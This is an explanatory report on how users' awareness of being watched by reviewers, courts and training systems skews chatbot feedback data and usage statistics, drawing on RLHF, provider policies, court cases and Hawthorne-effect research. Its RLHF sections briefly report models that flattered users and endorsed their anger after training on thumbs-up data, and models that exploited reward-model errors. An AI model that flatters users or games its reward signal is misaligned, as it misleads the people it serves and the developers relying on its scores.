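# How users' awareness of being observed changes the feedback data that trains AI models

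## How conversations become training data, and who can observe them

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that have learned from vast amounts of text to predict which words come next. The companies that run chatbots keep most conversations for at least a while, train later models on some of them, and compile statistics from them on what people use AI for. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists three main sources of training information: the public internet, data from partners, and material from users, human trainers and researchers. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read the privacy policies of six large US developers and concluded that all six appear to train on consumers' chats by default.

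Some users know or suspect that someone may read their conversations, and they may write differently than they would alone. An *observation effect* is a change in what a person writes, rates or shares because they believe someone or something is observing them. If such changes are common and lean in one direction, models learn from a skewed picture of what people want, and statistics on AI use are skewed in the same way.

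### From a message to a model

Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to tell his wife that he has lost his job, and adds that he has been drinking. The provider stores a *chat log*, which contains his words, the reply, and metadata such as the time and the model version. Automated classifiers may screen the exchange for signs of danger or abuse. Companies differ in what they do next, and few describe it in full.

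*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of how Meta improved the AI characters that people talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, over 15 versions of the model. The daily traffic was far too large to use in full. Meta first filtered out material that failed privacy and safety checks, then used software to compare the remaining messages by meaning and prune near-duplicates. Finally, it adjusted the proportions of the sample. For instance, at least 10% had to come from the opening turn of a conversation, and no single character could supply more than 3%. The training data therefore reflect engineers' choices as well as what users held back. A privacy filter, for example, may remove a message in which a user names his wife and his employer.

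Paid annotators work on the conversations that remain. At Meta, they see the character's description, the conversation so far and the latest reply or replies. They answer questions about quality, rank alternative replies by how engaging they find them, and rewrite poor ones. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Gemini's reviewers similarly judge whether replies were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models.

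The man can also judge the reply himself by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. ChatGPT sometimes shows two replies and asks which one the user prefers; *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) reproduces an example. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* allows the company to train on the entire conversation around a rating, even when the user has opted out of training.

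Whether a user replies or goes silent also serves as feedback. Nie and colleagues treated a further message within ten minutes as a sign that the last reply had worked. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for feedback in users' follow-up messages, such as requests for clarification, in two public collections of chat logs. Training on the content of that feedback improved a model's answers to short test questions but not to longer, harder ones. Follow-up messages are rather poor evidence of what users thought of the last reply.

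The text and the judgements can then go to three places. One is fine-tuning, the further training of a model on chosen examples. In Meta's version, users' conversations supplied the prompts, existing models wrote several candidate replies to each, and a scoring model rated the replies. The best reply to each prompt went into the training set if it scored above a threshold. Another place is the scoring model itself, discussed below.

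The third is *usage analytics*, statistics on what people use a chatbot for. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system Anthropic built to collect them. A model notes the topic and other features of each conversation, software groups similar conversations, and a model writes a title and summary for each group, with instructions to leave out private details. Analysts see the summaries and need not read the chats. On 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, the system recovered the categories with 94% accuracy. It also discards groups that come from too few accounts, which protects privacy but means analysts don't see rare subjects. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, in a 2025 working paper on ChatGPT, used another automated pipeline and found that messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70% of the total. If employees take their confidential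 work elsewhere, such figures overstate the shift in AI use away from work.

In a pipeline like Meta's, users' messages determine which situations the model is trained on, so a person who leaves out their drinking changes that set of situations. Users' ratings, together with annotators' ratings, determine what counts as a good reply. That standard changes when people upvote the replies they feel they ought to like.

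### How preferences become a score

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a model towards responses that a second model, the *reward model*, predicts people will prefer. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three basic steps: train a language model that can follow users' questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers highly. The reward model is trained on *preference labels*, which are records that a person judged one response better than another, or rated a response up or down.

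For comparisons between two replies, the standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Let $r(x, A)$ be the reward, or score, of reply $A$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ is then

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. If $A$ scores one point higher, people should choose it about 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. Training starts from the recorded choices and searches for the scores that make them most probable. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the choices reveal only differences between scores, since adding the same number to every score leaves each probability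 unchanged. The formula also doesn't include the reason for a choice, so if people pick the reply they would be comfortable being seen to pick, their discomfort with the other reply affects the reward model's scores as if it were a difference in quality.

In the last step, the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the scores are only estimates and a model trained hard enough on them will learn to exploit their errors. Nie and colleagues saw this with the twelfth version of their model. The reward model scored its replies above its predecessor's on 70.7% of prompts from real users, well above the usual range, but users' depth of engagement fell by 2.9% in a live test.

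RLHF is now one part of a larger training process. Lambert describes it as mostly about style and preferences that are hard to quantify. A newer method rewards models for answers that a program can check, as in mathematics or code, and users' embarrassment at being observed does not affect those checks. Observation effects on ratings should therefore matter most for tone, advice and conversation, where human approval is the only available measure.

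### Ordinary users and paid raters

Labels come from ordinary users and paid raters. Users rate replies to their own questions, when they choose to and without instructions. Paid raters mostly judge other people's conversations, follow guidelines, and know that someone may check their work. Companies also select these raters. Lodoen and Orchard report that OpenAI screened for annotators who agreed with one another, reaching 76% agreement, and that Anthropic chose people who wrote well and saw 63% agreement. Even supervised raters disagree on a large share of comparisons.

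Users rarely rate replies, but ratings from the users who choose to give them can change how a model behaves for everyone. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta, 2025) examines the "Love" reaction, a heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. About 0.1% of the model's messages received one. The hearts clustered in personal writing, recommendations and emotional bonding with the AI, and users often gave them to say goodbye. When the researchers trained a model to earn more hearts, the rate rose by up to 28% in a live test and the tone became noticeably bubblier. When they pushed the training too hard, the model began signing off with "Bye! Sending Love!"

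Something similar happened in public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to its GPT‑4o model that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. Among other changes, the company had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal. It wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and had probably amplified the problem, and it began withdrawing the update after three days. Nobody has shown that observation played a part in either case. Both do show that ordinary users' ratings can change a model's behaviour, and any effect of observation on those ratings would matter only if they can. Meta's character team found such signals noisy even after filtering and relied mainly on paid annotators.

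### Who may be watching

Several people and automated systems could see the message from the man who lost his job. Classifiers may scan it automatically, and a flag can lead to human review or action against an account. Anthropic used Clio to find and ban a network of spam accounts. Staff and contractors may also read the message, and OpenAI gives four reasons for such access: investigating abuse or a security incident, support and troubleshooting, legal matters, and improving its models. Courts and police may demand it. If he used an account that his employer administers, someone at the firm may be able to see it. His wife may open the chat history on a tablet they share. The learning system itself may also carry details into his next conversation through a memory feature, or patterns from many such conversations into a later model.

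Each observer poses a different risk. A contractor will probably never meet him, so he mostly risks embarrassment. His wife knows him, and even a glance from her would defeat the purpose of the conversation. A court could use his words about drinking against him in a custody dispute. Deleting the chat hides it from his wife, and opting out of training removes one reason staff may read it. But a provider may have to keep logs for legal reasons whatever he chooses, so someone who fears a court can reliably protect himself only by leaving the sentence out.

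King and colleagues found that developers typically exclude business customers' data from training, and Tamkin and colleagues left business accounts out of their usage figures. If people are cautious on company accounts because their employer may be watching, that caution therefore mostly stays out of the training data and those figures. It can affect them when people do office work on personal accounts or carry habits learned at work into their personal use.

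The learning system is the only observer that users may want to be observed by. A person who believes the model learns from their clicks has a reason to click in ways meant to influence it, even without any shame or danger. All of these claims are inferred from users' incentives, and few experiments have tested chatbot users directly. In each case, users respond to whoever they imagine is watching, which may have little to do with who actually is.

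### Four ways the data can change

*Self-censorship* means leaving out a topic, a detail or a whole conversation for fear of who might see it. People can also replace real details with invented ones. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), students worked through set tasks with a chatbot, and one preferred inventing email addresses to blanking them out, because the chatbot might otherwise lack the context it needed. Unlike a blank, an invented detail doesn't show that anything is missing, so neither an analyst nor the training process can distinguish it from a real one.

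Users can also make themselves look better than they are. A man who drinks a bottle a night might ask on behalf of "a friend", or say he has a glass or two. The log still contains a conversation about drinking, but with the facts softened, so a model trained on many such logs will learn from milder problems than its users have.

*Strategic behaviour* means acting differently to influence what a learning system does later. For example, a user who found a blunt answer useful might still mark it down in the hope of getting gentler answers next time. The formula then uses the label as a rating of the current answer, even though it records what the user wants from future ones.

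People may also keep their conversations out of the dataset. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), a small study of students, three participants mentioned using ChatGPT's temporary chats, two mentioned removing chat histories, and two mentioned opting out of training. These departures produce *selection bias*, error that arises because the people or conversations in a dataset differ from those left out. Users may feel free to write candidly in a temporary chat, in which case the frankest conversations are excluded from training.

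### The missing baseline

Measuring an observation effect requires comparing what a person writes when they believe they are being observed with what the same person would have written otherwise. Chat logs can contain at most one of the two. Unrecorded conversations, such as those with a model running on the user's own computer, leave no logs for comparison. Logs of recorded conversations don't show what users believed, so researchers can't use them to distinguish users who never think about reviewers from those who imagine one reading every line.

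*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) explains that WildChat, a widely used public set of ChatGPT conversations, came from people who agreed to the anonymous collection of their transcripts in exchange for free access. Comparing WildChat with a provider's private logs does not isolate the effect of that consent, because the users and the products differ too. For example, Tamkin and colleagues found many requests for image-generation prompts in WildChat, which probably has more to do with who came for free access than with how they felt about being recorded.

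Donated histories partly avoid the problem. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), researchers recruited 300 users who requested their past ChatGPT conversations under the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, and shared them. The request came after the conversations, so the study itself should not have affected what users typed. But the provider was already storing the conversations, and the donors agreed to share them despite knowing the risks. Each donor also needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity to qualify. The histories exclude temporary and deleted chats, so even willing donors cannot share the conversations they most wanted to keep private.

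## What users know about who can read their chats

Observation can change what users write only if they think, while writing, that someone might read it. If they don't, a contractor who reads the chat a month later cannot have influenced it. What providers and courts do with chats therefore affects the data mainly through what people have heard about it.

### What the providers' terms allow

*You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compared the policies, help pages and on-screen notices of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek in February 2026. All five providers train on consumers' chats by default and reserve the right to have people read them. Only Gemini's interface displayed a warning about reviewers, which advised users to leave out anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Christakis worked from public documents and did not audit the companies,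 so the comparison covers what they permit themselves to do, which may be more than they actually do.

The terms differ more on how long providers keep chats. One provider stores them for 30 days if the user refuses to allow training on them and for five years if the user agrees, though deleting a chat shortens that period. Another can keep chats that a reviewer has seen for up to three years after the user deletes them. OpenAI promises in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that it will remove a deleted ChatGPT chat from the user's account immediately and from its systems within 30 days, unless it must keep the chat for legal or security reasons.

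Temporary, incognito or private modes generally keep a conversation out of the visible history and training data, and they limit or turn off the chatbot's memory. But providers still store these chats briefly and can open them to run the service or investigate abuse, so these modes hide a chat from family better than from the company's staff.

Opting out also doesn't always keep a conversation out of training. OpenAI and at least one other company can train on a whole conversation because the user rated one reply. Christakis found at least two providers whose thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons override the user's earlier refusal in this way. Someone who opted out and then rated a reply would keep writing, believing that the conversation was excluded.

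Advertising may make users more aware that the provider has access to their chats. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing adverts on ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid tiers in the United States. It personalises them by default and, if memory is on, uses past chats to choose them. An advert that matched something personal a user had said in an earlier chat would probably remind them of the company's access more effectively than a privacy policy.

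### The people who read chats

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, September 2026) reported from leaked documents that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes whole conversations, and to rate and criticise the replies. Part of their work was to make the model flatter users less and present itself as human less often. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledged that sensitive details can get through.

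Reviewers may learn a good deal about a person without seeing their name. According to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), they can see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt, which sometimes shows how the person has used the chatbot before and where they may live. OpenAI warns that its filtering software can miss uncommon identifiers. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it limits what contractors see, but that those working on personalisation may access certain personal information.

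Anthropic also confirmed that people review its users' chats. Constantin reports that this applies to users who turn on the relevant setting, and that Anthropic removes account identifiers first. That wording suggests the setting is off by default, but Christakis lists Claude among the services that train on chats by default. Even a user who followed the press coverage could therefore be unsure which default applied to them.

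404 Media, which published Cox's report, asked OpenAI where it tells users that humans may read their chats. OpenAI did not answer before publication and later pointed to a help page. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably didn't know humans might read their chats. This is one worker's guess, but it fits the survey results below. European law requires more than a help page that users might find. According to Constantin, the EU's Court of Justice held in September 2025 that a company must inform people when it collects their data, whether or not the eventual recipient could identify them.

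Two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action over human review in September 2026. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they allege that OpenAI misled them about their privacy because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. As noted above, OpenAI told the press that it withholds usernames, tries to remove personal details and has a help page on the subject.

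OpenAI has used a stronger defence in a separate case, in which a user claims it disclosed her queries to Meta and Google. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that the company argues she consented to terms that expressly state that users' prompts may go to third parties. Her consent may be enough to win the lawsuit, but it is poor evidence of what she had in mind when she typed, since people often accept terms without reading them.

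### Chat logs in the New York Times case

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. By late May 2025, a court had ordered the company to keep consumers' ChatGPT conversations indefinitely. While the order lasted, chats that users deleted disappeared from their screens but stayed on OpenAI's servers. The order covered the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and many customers of OpenAI's programming interface, but not the Enterprise and Edu versions.

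OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. TechRound reported that Magistrate Judge Ona Wang signed the order confirming this on 9 October. Later that month, OpenAI wrote that it would still keep a limited set of user data from April to September 2025, and that only a small legal and security team could open it.

The New York Times also asked to examine conversations, first 1.4 billion of them in May 2025 and later 20 million. According to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), the smaller set was a random sample of consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024, and the Times hoped to find people using ChatGPT to get around its paywall. OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the relevant chats.

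Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample on 7 November 2025. On 2 December she declined to reconsider, writing that OpenAI had not shown how the disclosure endangered users once the company had removed identifying details and a protective order restricted access, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) reports that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026. The proposal to search for relevant chats also failed, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

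OpenAI then complied. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* also points out that Anthropic had been willing to hand over five million of its users' conversations in another case. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that Wang issued a larger order on 9 March 2026, telling OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs that predate its filter against reproducing protected books and articles.

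The danger to any one user is small, because lawyers and their consultants can examine the 20 million chats only under tight controls and are looking for newspaper articles. But probably few people know about those safeguards. OpenAI, which had a strong interest in turning the public against the demand, told its users that the Times wanted "your private ChatGPT conversations". A reader could easily have concluded that their own chats would go to a newsroom with their name attached.

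### A defendant's chats with Claude

Users face a different danger when investigators are interested in them personally. Bradley Heppner, a company executive, knew he was the target of a federal fraud investigation when he used Claude, on his own initiative, to work out what he might argue in his defence. He later shared the results with his lawyers. When FBI agents arrested him in November 2025, they searched his home and seized material including about 31 documents that recorded these exchanges. His lawyers claimed attorney–client privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to obtain legal advice.

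Judge Jed Rakoff rejected the claim from the bench on 10 February 2026 and gave his reasons a week later in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026). The simplest reason was that Claude is not a lawyer. He also found that the exchanges were not confidential. Anthropic told users in its privacy policy that it collected their inputs and Claude's outputs, used them for training, and might disclose personal data to third parties, including regulators. It could do so in connection with a dispute even without a subpoena. Rakoff concluded that Heppner could have had no "reasonable expectation of confidentiality".

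Whether Heppner was seeking legal advice was harder to decide, because he had meant to talk to his lawyers. Rakoff answered that the lawyers had not directed him to use Claude, and that Claude disclaims giving legal advice. Had they directed him, Claude might arguably have counted as their agent. Sharing the documents with the lawyers afterwards could not make the documents privileged. Heppner also gave up the privilege in any privileged information he typed into Claude.

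Heppner's lawyers also relied on the work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation. Rakoff held that the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking. Heppner had written the documents on his own initiative, and they didn't reflect his lawyers' strategy at the time.

This part of the ruling is the most open to dispute. In *Shih v. Petal Card* (2021), a magistrate judge in the same district had protected a litigant's own preparatory communications without requiring proof that a lawyer directed the work. Rakoff disagreed and noted that the decision didn't bind him. His ruling doesn't bind other district judges either, so another judge may protect the chats of a defendant who prepares a case with a chatbot.

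The finding on confidentiality matters most for observation effects. Rakoff based his view of what Heppner could reasonably expect on what the policy told users. A court can hold people to terms they never read, but those terms affect what people type only if they know about them. Heppner discussed his defence with Claude while under investigation, which suggests that he either didn't know Anthropic's terms or didn't expect them to matter. If many people are like him, the logs show little caution even though the law gives users good reason for it.

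### Lawsuits and police referrals

*The Washington Post* counted 12 public court cases citing chatbot conversations in the two years to August 2026, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected*. The true number is probably higher, because much of the evidence from investigations and lawsuits never becomes public. In one case, a teenager sued four social media companies over addiction and harm to his mental health, and the defence obtained his ChatGPT history, which included a question about his father's comments on a possible settlement. A lawyer at the firm that represented him said the messages had no effect on the outcome. He added that a fifteen-year-old may tell a chatbot things he would not tell a therapist, without realising that a defence expert could quote them.

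Companies can also contact the police themselves. OpenAI uses software to detect conversations that may involve dangerous behaviour, which staff can then review. TechSpot reports that if reviewers decide a user poses a credible and immediate threat to someone else, OpenAI may alert the police. In one Florida case, OpenAI contacted the FBI about a man who had repeatedly described plans to harm his ex-girlfriend. Local police found that he had sent her anonymous messages, and in August 2026 he pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation.

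OpenAI has not said how often it makes such reports. It does publish figures on requests from governments and police, and in the second half of 2025 it disclosed data from more than 80 accounts, over four times as many as a year earlier. That is roughly one account in ten million, based on the 900 million users that Cox cites. The figure leaves out chats that police find by searching a suspect's phone, without going through OpenAI. The risk is still remote for nearly everyone, and people who hold back for fear of the police are probably responding to stories like the one from Florida rather than to the odds.

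### What people say they know

The most direct figures on awareness come from the search engine company DuckDuckGo, which stands to gain from them because its private chatbot, Duck.ai, competes with the large AI companies. It promotes Duck.ai alongside the results. For its *Survey*, DuckDuckGo questioned 1,944 American adults through an online panel between 17 and 27 June 2026. It set quotas so that the sample matched the census on age, gender and region, and reported the answers unweighted. The stated margin of error is about 2.2 percentage points, which doesn't cover any difference between people who answer online surveys and people who don't.

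In a DuckDuckGo survey, only 25% of respondents knew that courts or law enforcement can subpoena AI chats, and 53% didn't know, or weren't sure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default. DuckDuckGo also asked about six facts, including that staff can review chats and that employers can access work accounts. Of all respondents, 43% knew none of the six, compared with about a third of those who described themselves as active AI users.

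These figures may overstate what users know, because DuckDuckGo asked people whether they knew a series of facts, and it is easy to say yes to something that sounds plausible. Including false statements would have caught some of those answers. Christakis cites a study by Julia Ive and colleagues in which 76% of participants lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks of chatbots. Understanding risks is a broader test than recognising a single fact, so the results can't be compared directly, but the study suggests that DuckDuckGo's commercial interest does not fully explain its low figures.

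People can be wary even if they don't know specific facts about who can read their chats. In DuckDuckGo's sample, 39% had no trust in large AI companies to protect their data, well above the share who knew about subpoenas. Someone who assumes that "they can see everything" might leave out as much as someone who has read *Heppner*.

In DuckDuckGo's survey, 32% of AI users said they had told a chatbot something they had kept from a close friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. Among users who called themselves AI enthusiasts, the figure was 56%. DuckDuckGo did not report whether the people who confided knew least about who can read their chats, so the survey doesn't show whether knowing this makes people hold back.

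### How many users could be reacting

If these figures are roughly right, about a quarter of American adults could be reacting to knowing that a court can obtain their chats, and just under half to knowing that companies train on them by default. Perhaps two-thirds of active users know at least one of the six facts, but some of those facts would give a person little reason to feel watched, such as that deletion settings vary between providers.

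Far fewer people probably think about who can read their chats while typing than can answer survey questions about it correctly. Someone may answer correctly and not think of it a month later, when she asks a chatbot about a lump in her breast. General distrust, however, can make people cautious even if they would fail every survey question. The survey figures are therefore a rough guide to how many people could react to being observed, and the true number could be higher.

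A little arithmetic shows how awareness affects the data. Suppose that a share $k$ of the conversations in which people would naturally raise some subject come from users who have an observer in mind, and that these users leave the subject out a fraction $d$ of the time. The logs then lose a fraction

$$\text{loss} = k \times d$$

of the mentions they would otherwise contain. If $k$ is 25% and $d$ is 20%, the loss is 5%. These numbers are only an illustration. $k$ is also a share of conversations and not of people, so heavy users count for more, and DuckDuckGo's figures suggest that active users are somewhat better informed than the public.

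A steady observation effect makes a subject look rarer than it is, and a change in awareness can also create a false trend. Suppose awareness doubles, so that $k$ rises to 50%, while each aware user remains as cautious as before. The loss becomes 10%. Analysts who once counted 95 mentions of debt now count 90, and they may report that people are asking about debt less often.

Users have had many occasions to learn who can read their chats. In July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the company could have to produce users' most sensitive conversations in a lawsuit, as Smith (2025) reported in *OpenAI is reading your conversations with ChatGPT*. The dispute over the 20 million chats followed that autumn, and *Heppner* came in February 2026. Regulators can also add to the publicity deliberately. When Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million, it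 ordered six months of public information advertising on television and radio, according to Constantin.

DuckDuckGo's survey came after all of these events, yet three-quarters of its respondents didn't know about subpoenas. Publicity about chatbot privacy evidently reaches a limited audience. Without an earlier survey that asked the same questions, nobody can tell whether the 25% who did know was an increase. The June figures provide a baseline for measuring any effect of the reports on court cases and contractors that appeared in August and September.

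Users' beliefs could also lag behind improvements in privacy. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that it was developing encryption that would make conversations unreadable even to the company. Automated systems would pass only serious dangers to a small team of reviewers. Users who remembered the headlines about contractors and courts might keep leaving things out of their chats long after most of those readers had lost access.

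## What Hawthorne and social-desirability research establishes

Research on how strongly people react to an observer long predates chatbots, and nearly all the evidence comes from factories, hospitals and surveys. Researchers often call this reaction the *Hawthorne effect*, a change in behaviour caused by knowing that one is being studied. The effect is named after a factory near Chicago, though it probably never happened there, at least in its famous form.

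### What happened at the Hawthorne Works

In 1924 the US National Research Council wanted to know whether better lighting made workers more productive. Western Electric, which made telephone equipment for AT&T, agreed to test this at its Hawthorne plant. Engineers varied the artificial light in three departments where women assembled relays (the switches in telephone exchanges) and wound coils of wire. After the first winter they continued the experiments in only one department. In the last phase they moved its workers to a room with blacked-out windows, lowered the light in steps to about an eighth of its starting level, and kept it there for one day.

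A longer study began in April 1927. Five women assembled relays in a separate test room for 270 weeks while researchers changed their rest breaks, working hours and pay. The study ended in June 1932, when the women lost their jobs because of the Depression.

In the textbook version of the Hawthorne experiments, output rose after every change, even when the researchers dimmed the lights or took away breaks. The psychologist John French named the supposed effect in 1953 and attributed the gains solely to the special attention the women received. Jones (1992), in *Was There a Hawthorne Effect?*, pointed out that French cited only one account of the experiments, and that this account used no statistics beyond simple correlations.

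Jones carried out the missing analysis for the relay room. He compared each woman's hourly output in the weeks before and after a change, first for the 24 weeks that opened a new phase of the experiment and then for all 88 weeks in which any recorded condition changed. Output hardly changed in either comparison. When he allowed for illness, weather, faulty materials and the direct effects of the changes, the estimates were positive for some women and negative for others. He concluded that there was "slender or no evidence" of a Hawthorne effect.

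His method could not detect an effect of the test room as a whole, because the researchers had no comparable group outside it. Other changes could also have raised output in that room. In the eighth week the researchers began to pay the women according to their small group's output. In January 1928 they replaced two women who had apparently been holding back their work. Those two had averaged about 52 relays an hour, and their replacements averaged about 70 and 73.

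Levitt and List (2009), in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, found the data from the lighting experiments, which most people believed no longer existed, in archives in Milwaukee and Boston. In the first year, output rose to roughly 10% above its starting level and fell when the experiments paused for the summer, as the usual account of the Hawthorne effect would predict. But the following year, output also rose in the two rooms that had left the experiment, and it fell in all three rooms the next summer because summers were less productive.

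The timing of the lighting changes may also explain the story that every change raised output. The engineers altered the lights on Sundays, when the factory was closed, so new conditions always began on a Monday. Output was very low on Saturdays and rose sharply on Mondays, whether or not the lights had changed. Comparing the last day under the old lighting with the first day under the new would usually have shown an improvement.

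Levitt and List call the famous descriptions of the data "entirely fictional", but they did find weak signs of a Hawthorne effect. Output was 3–4% higher while experiments were under way, although this difference disappeared when they controlled for month-to-month changes in each room. Workers also responded more to artificial light, which they knew the researchers controlled, than to daylight, but a typical change in artificial light raised output by less than 1%. Izawa, French and Hedge (2011) also went back to the archives for *Shining New Light on the Hawthorne Illumination Experiments*, and they attribute the contradictions between earlier accounts to the use of second-hand sources.

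Jones repeats an anecdote from the lighting tests that has more to do with ratings than with productivity. An electrician pretended to change the lighting but only replaced the bulbs with others of the same power. The women then commented on whether they preferred the old light or the new. This looks like a *demand effect*, a change in an experiment's result because participants do what they think the researchers want. The light was the same, but the electrician's visit implied that the women should have an opinion.

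### The search for a single effect

People may still change their behavior when observed, even though the original Hawthorne evidence is weak. In *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect*, McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne (2014) found 19 studies designed to measure such an effect, 18 of them in health research. Twelve produced at least some statistically significant evidence of it, five clearly found no effect, and two were too small to tell.

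The studies had little in common. In Sweden, 95% of people interviewed before an election went on to vote, compared with 93% of those interviewed afterwards. Paediatricians who let researchers tape their consultations prescribed unnecessary antibiotics in 17% of viral cases, compared with 46% when nobody was taping. The paediatricians believed the study was about communication, so they may have become more careful in general. McCambridge and colleagues thought this comparison was probably biased, however. Obstetricians who knew that researchers were checking their estimates of babies' weight were no more accurate than before, perhaps because trying harder doesn't help much with such a guess.

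McCambridge and colleagues combined the 14 studies with yes-or-no outcomes and obtained an odds ratio of 1.17. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a share $p_0$ of people do something when unobserved, an odds ratio $R$ implies that the share under observation is

$$p_1 = \frac{R\,p_0}{1 - p_0 + R\,p_0}.$$

If half of people would show a behaviour anyway, an odds ratio of 1.17 raises the share from 50% to 54%. The five randomised trials gave an odds ratio of 1.06, which raises the share to about 51.5% and is statistically compatible with no effect.

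These averages mean little, because about 93% of the variation between the 14 results came from real differences between the studies rather than chance. Some of the studies may not even have measured a response to observation. In one trial, 11 of 123 men who completed a questionnaire about prostate testing went on to have a test, compared with 2 of 126 who received no questionnaire. The questions may have prompted the men to consider a test for the first time, which is different from making them want to impress a researcher. McCambridge and colleagues concluded that there is no single Hawthorne effect. A companion article, *Research participation effects* (McCambridge, Kypri and Elbourne, 2014), proposed that broader term for the various ways in which taking part in research can change people.

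A later review, *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care* (Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues, 2022), gives more reason for caution about large effects. It combined 15 newer studies of outpatients, healthy people and their doctors. The overall odds ratio was 1.41, which would raise a 50% rate to 59%. But the seven weakest studies gave an odds ratio of 1.79, while the eight better ones gave only 1.04, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect.

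Several of those studies compared people who had agreed to take part with people who hadn't, and such groups would differ even if no one were observed. Berkhout and colleagues count this selection bias as part of the Hawthorne effect, but researchers studying chat logs need to separate it from changes in behavior caused by being observed.

### Clean hands and the person in the room

Effects are much larger in studies of hand hygiene in hospitals, where staff know what they ought to do. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation*, trained two sets of observers at a hospital in Taiwan. One set watched openly. The other, mostly medical students, memorised what they saw during their ordinary ward work and wrote it down later. Across 3,047 pairs of observations, matched by department, occupation, place and time, staff cleaned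 their hands on 78% of the occasions that required it when observed openly and 55% when observed covertly.

Open observation raised the recorded rate much more for nurses than for doctors, enough to reverse their ranking. Open observers recorded 84% for nurses and 68% for doctors, but covert observers recorded 54% for nurses and 57% for doctors. A hospital that relied on open observation would have told its doctors to follow the nurses' example. Usage analytics could mislead in the same way. If older users were warier of being observed than younger ones, a company comparing what the two groups ask about would partly be measuring that difference in wariness.

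Hospitals also offer a rare comparison between being watched by a person and being recorded by a machine. Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026), in *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, studied a German intensive care unit whose hand-sanitiser dispensers reported every use over Wi-Fi. On ten mornings, a student openly watched the staff in two rooms. Between seven and eight o'clock, staff in those rooms used the dispensers 2.56 times per patient on those mornings and 1.37 times on mornings without the student. As soon as the student left, use returned to its previous level.

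Staff followed the hygiene rules 70% of the time in front of the student, and Rahe and colleagues estimate that the normal rate was about 53%. They also report 3.9 uses per patient per hour with the student present and 2.6 without, which is a third lower. If compliance differed by the same proportion, the normal rate may have been nearer 47%.

The dispensers were recording the whole time, and staff probably knew this because they had received feedback on how much sanitiser they used. They still did not keep up the level they reached in front of a student. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* describes a similar pattern in an intensive care unit in São Paulo. Sensors recorded 40% compliance when no human observer was present. When a person was also observing, the person recorded 65% and the sensors 71%. Some of the gap between observed and unobserved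 compliance may come from the hours covered, because the sensors ran day and night.

These results suggest that automatic recording, the kind used for every chat, has much less influence than a person in the room. But neither study included a period without recording, so they can't show whether the machines had a small effect. The German dispensers also recorded rooms rather than individuals, whereas a chat log belongs to a particular account.

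### Whether people get used to it

An observation effect can end because the observer leaves, as in the German unit, or because people get used to an observer who stays. Only the second is habituation, and it matters more for chatbots because their providers never visibly stop keeping logs.

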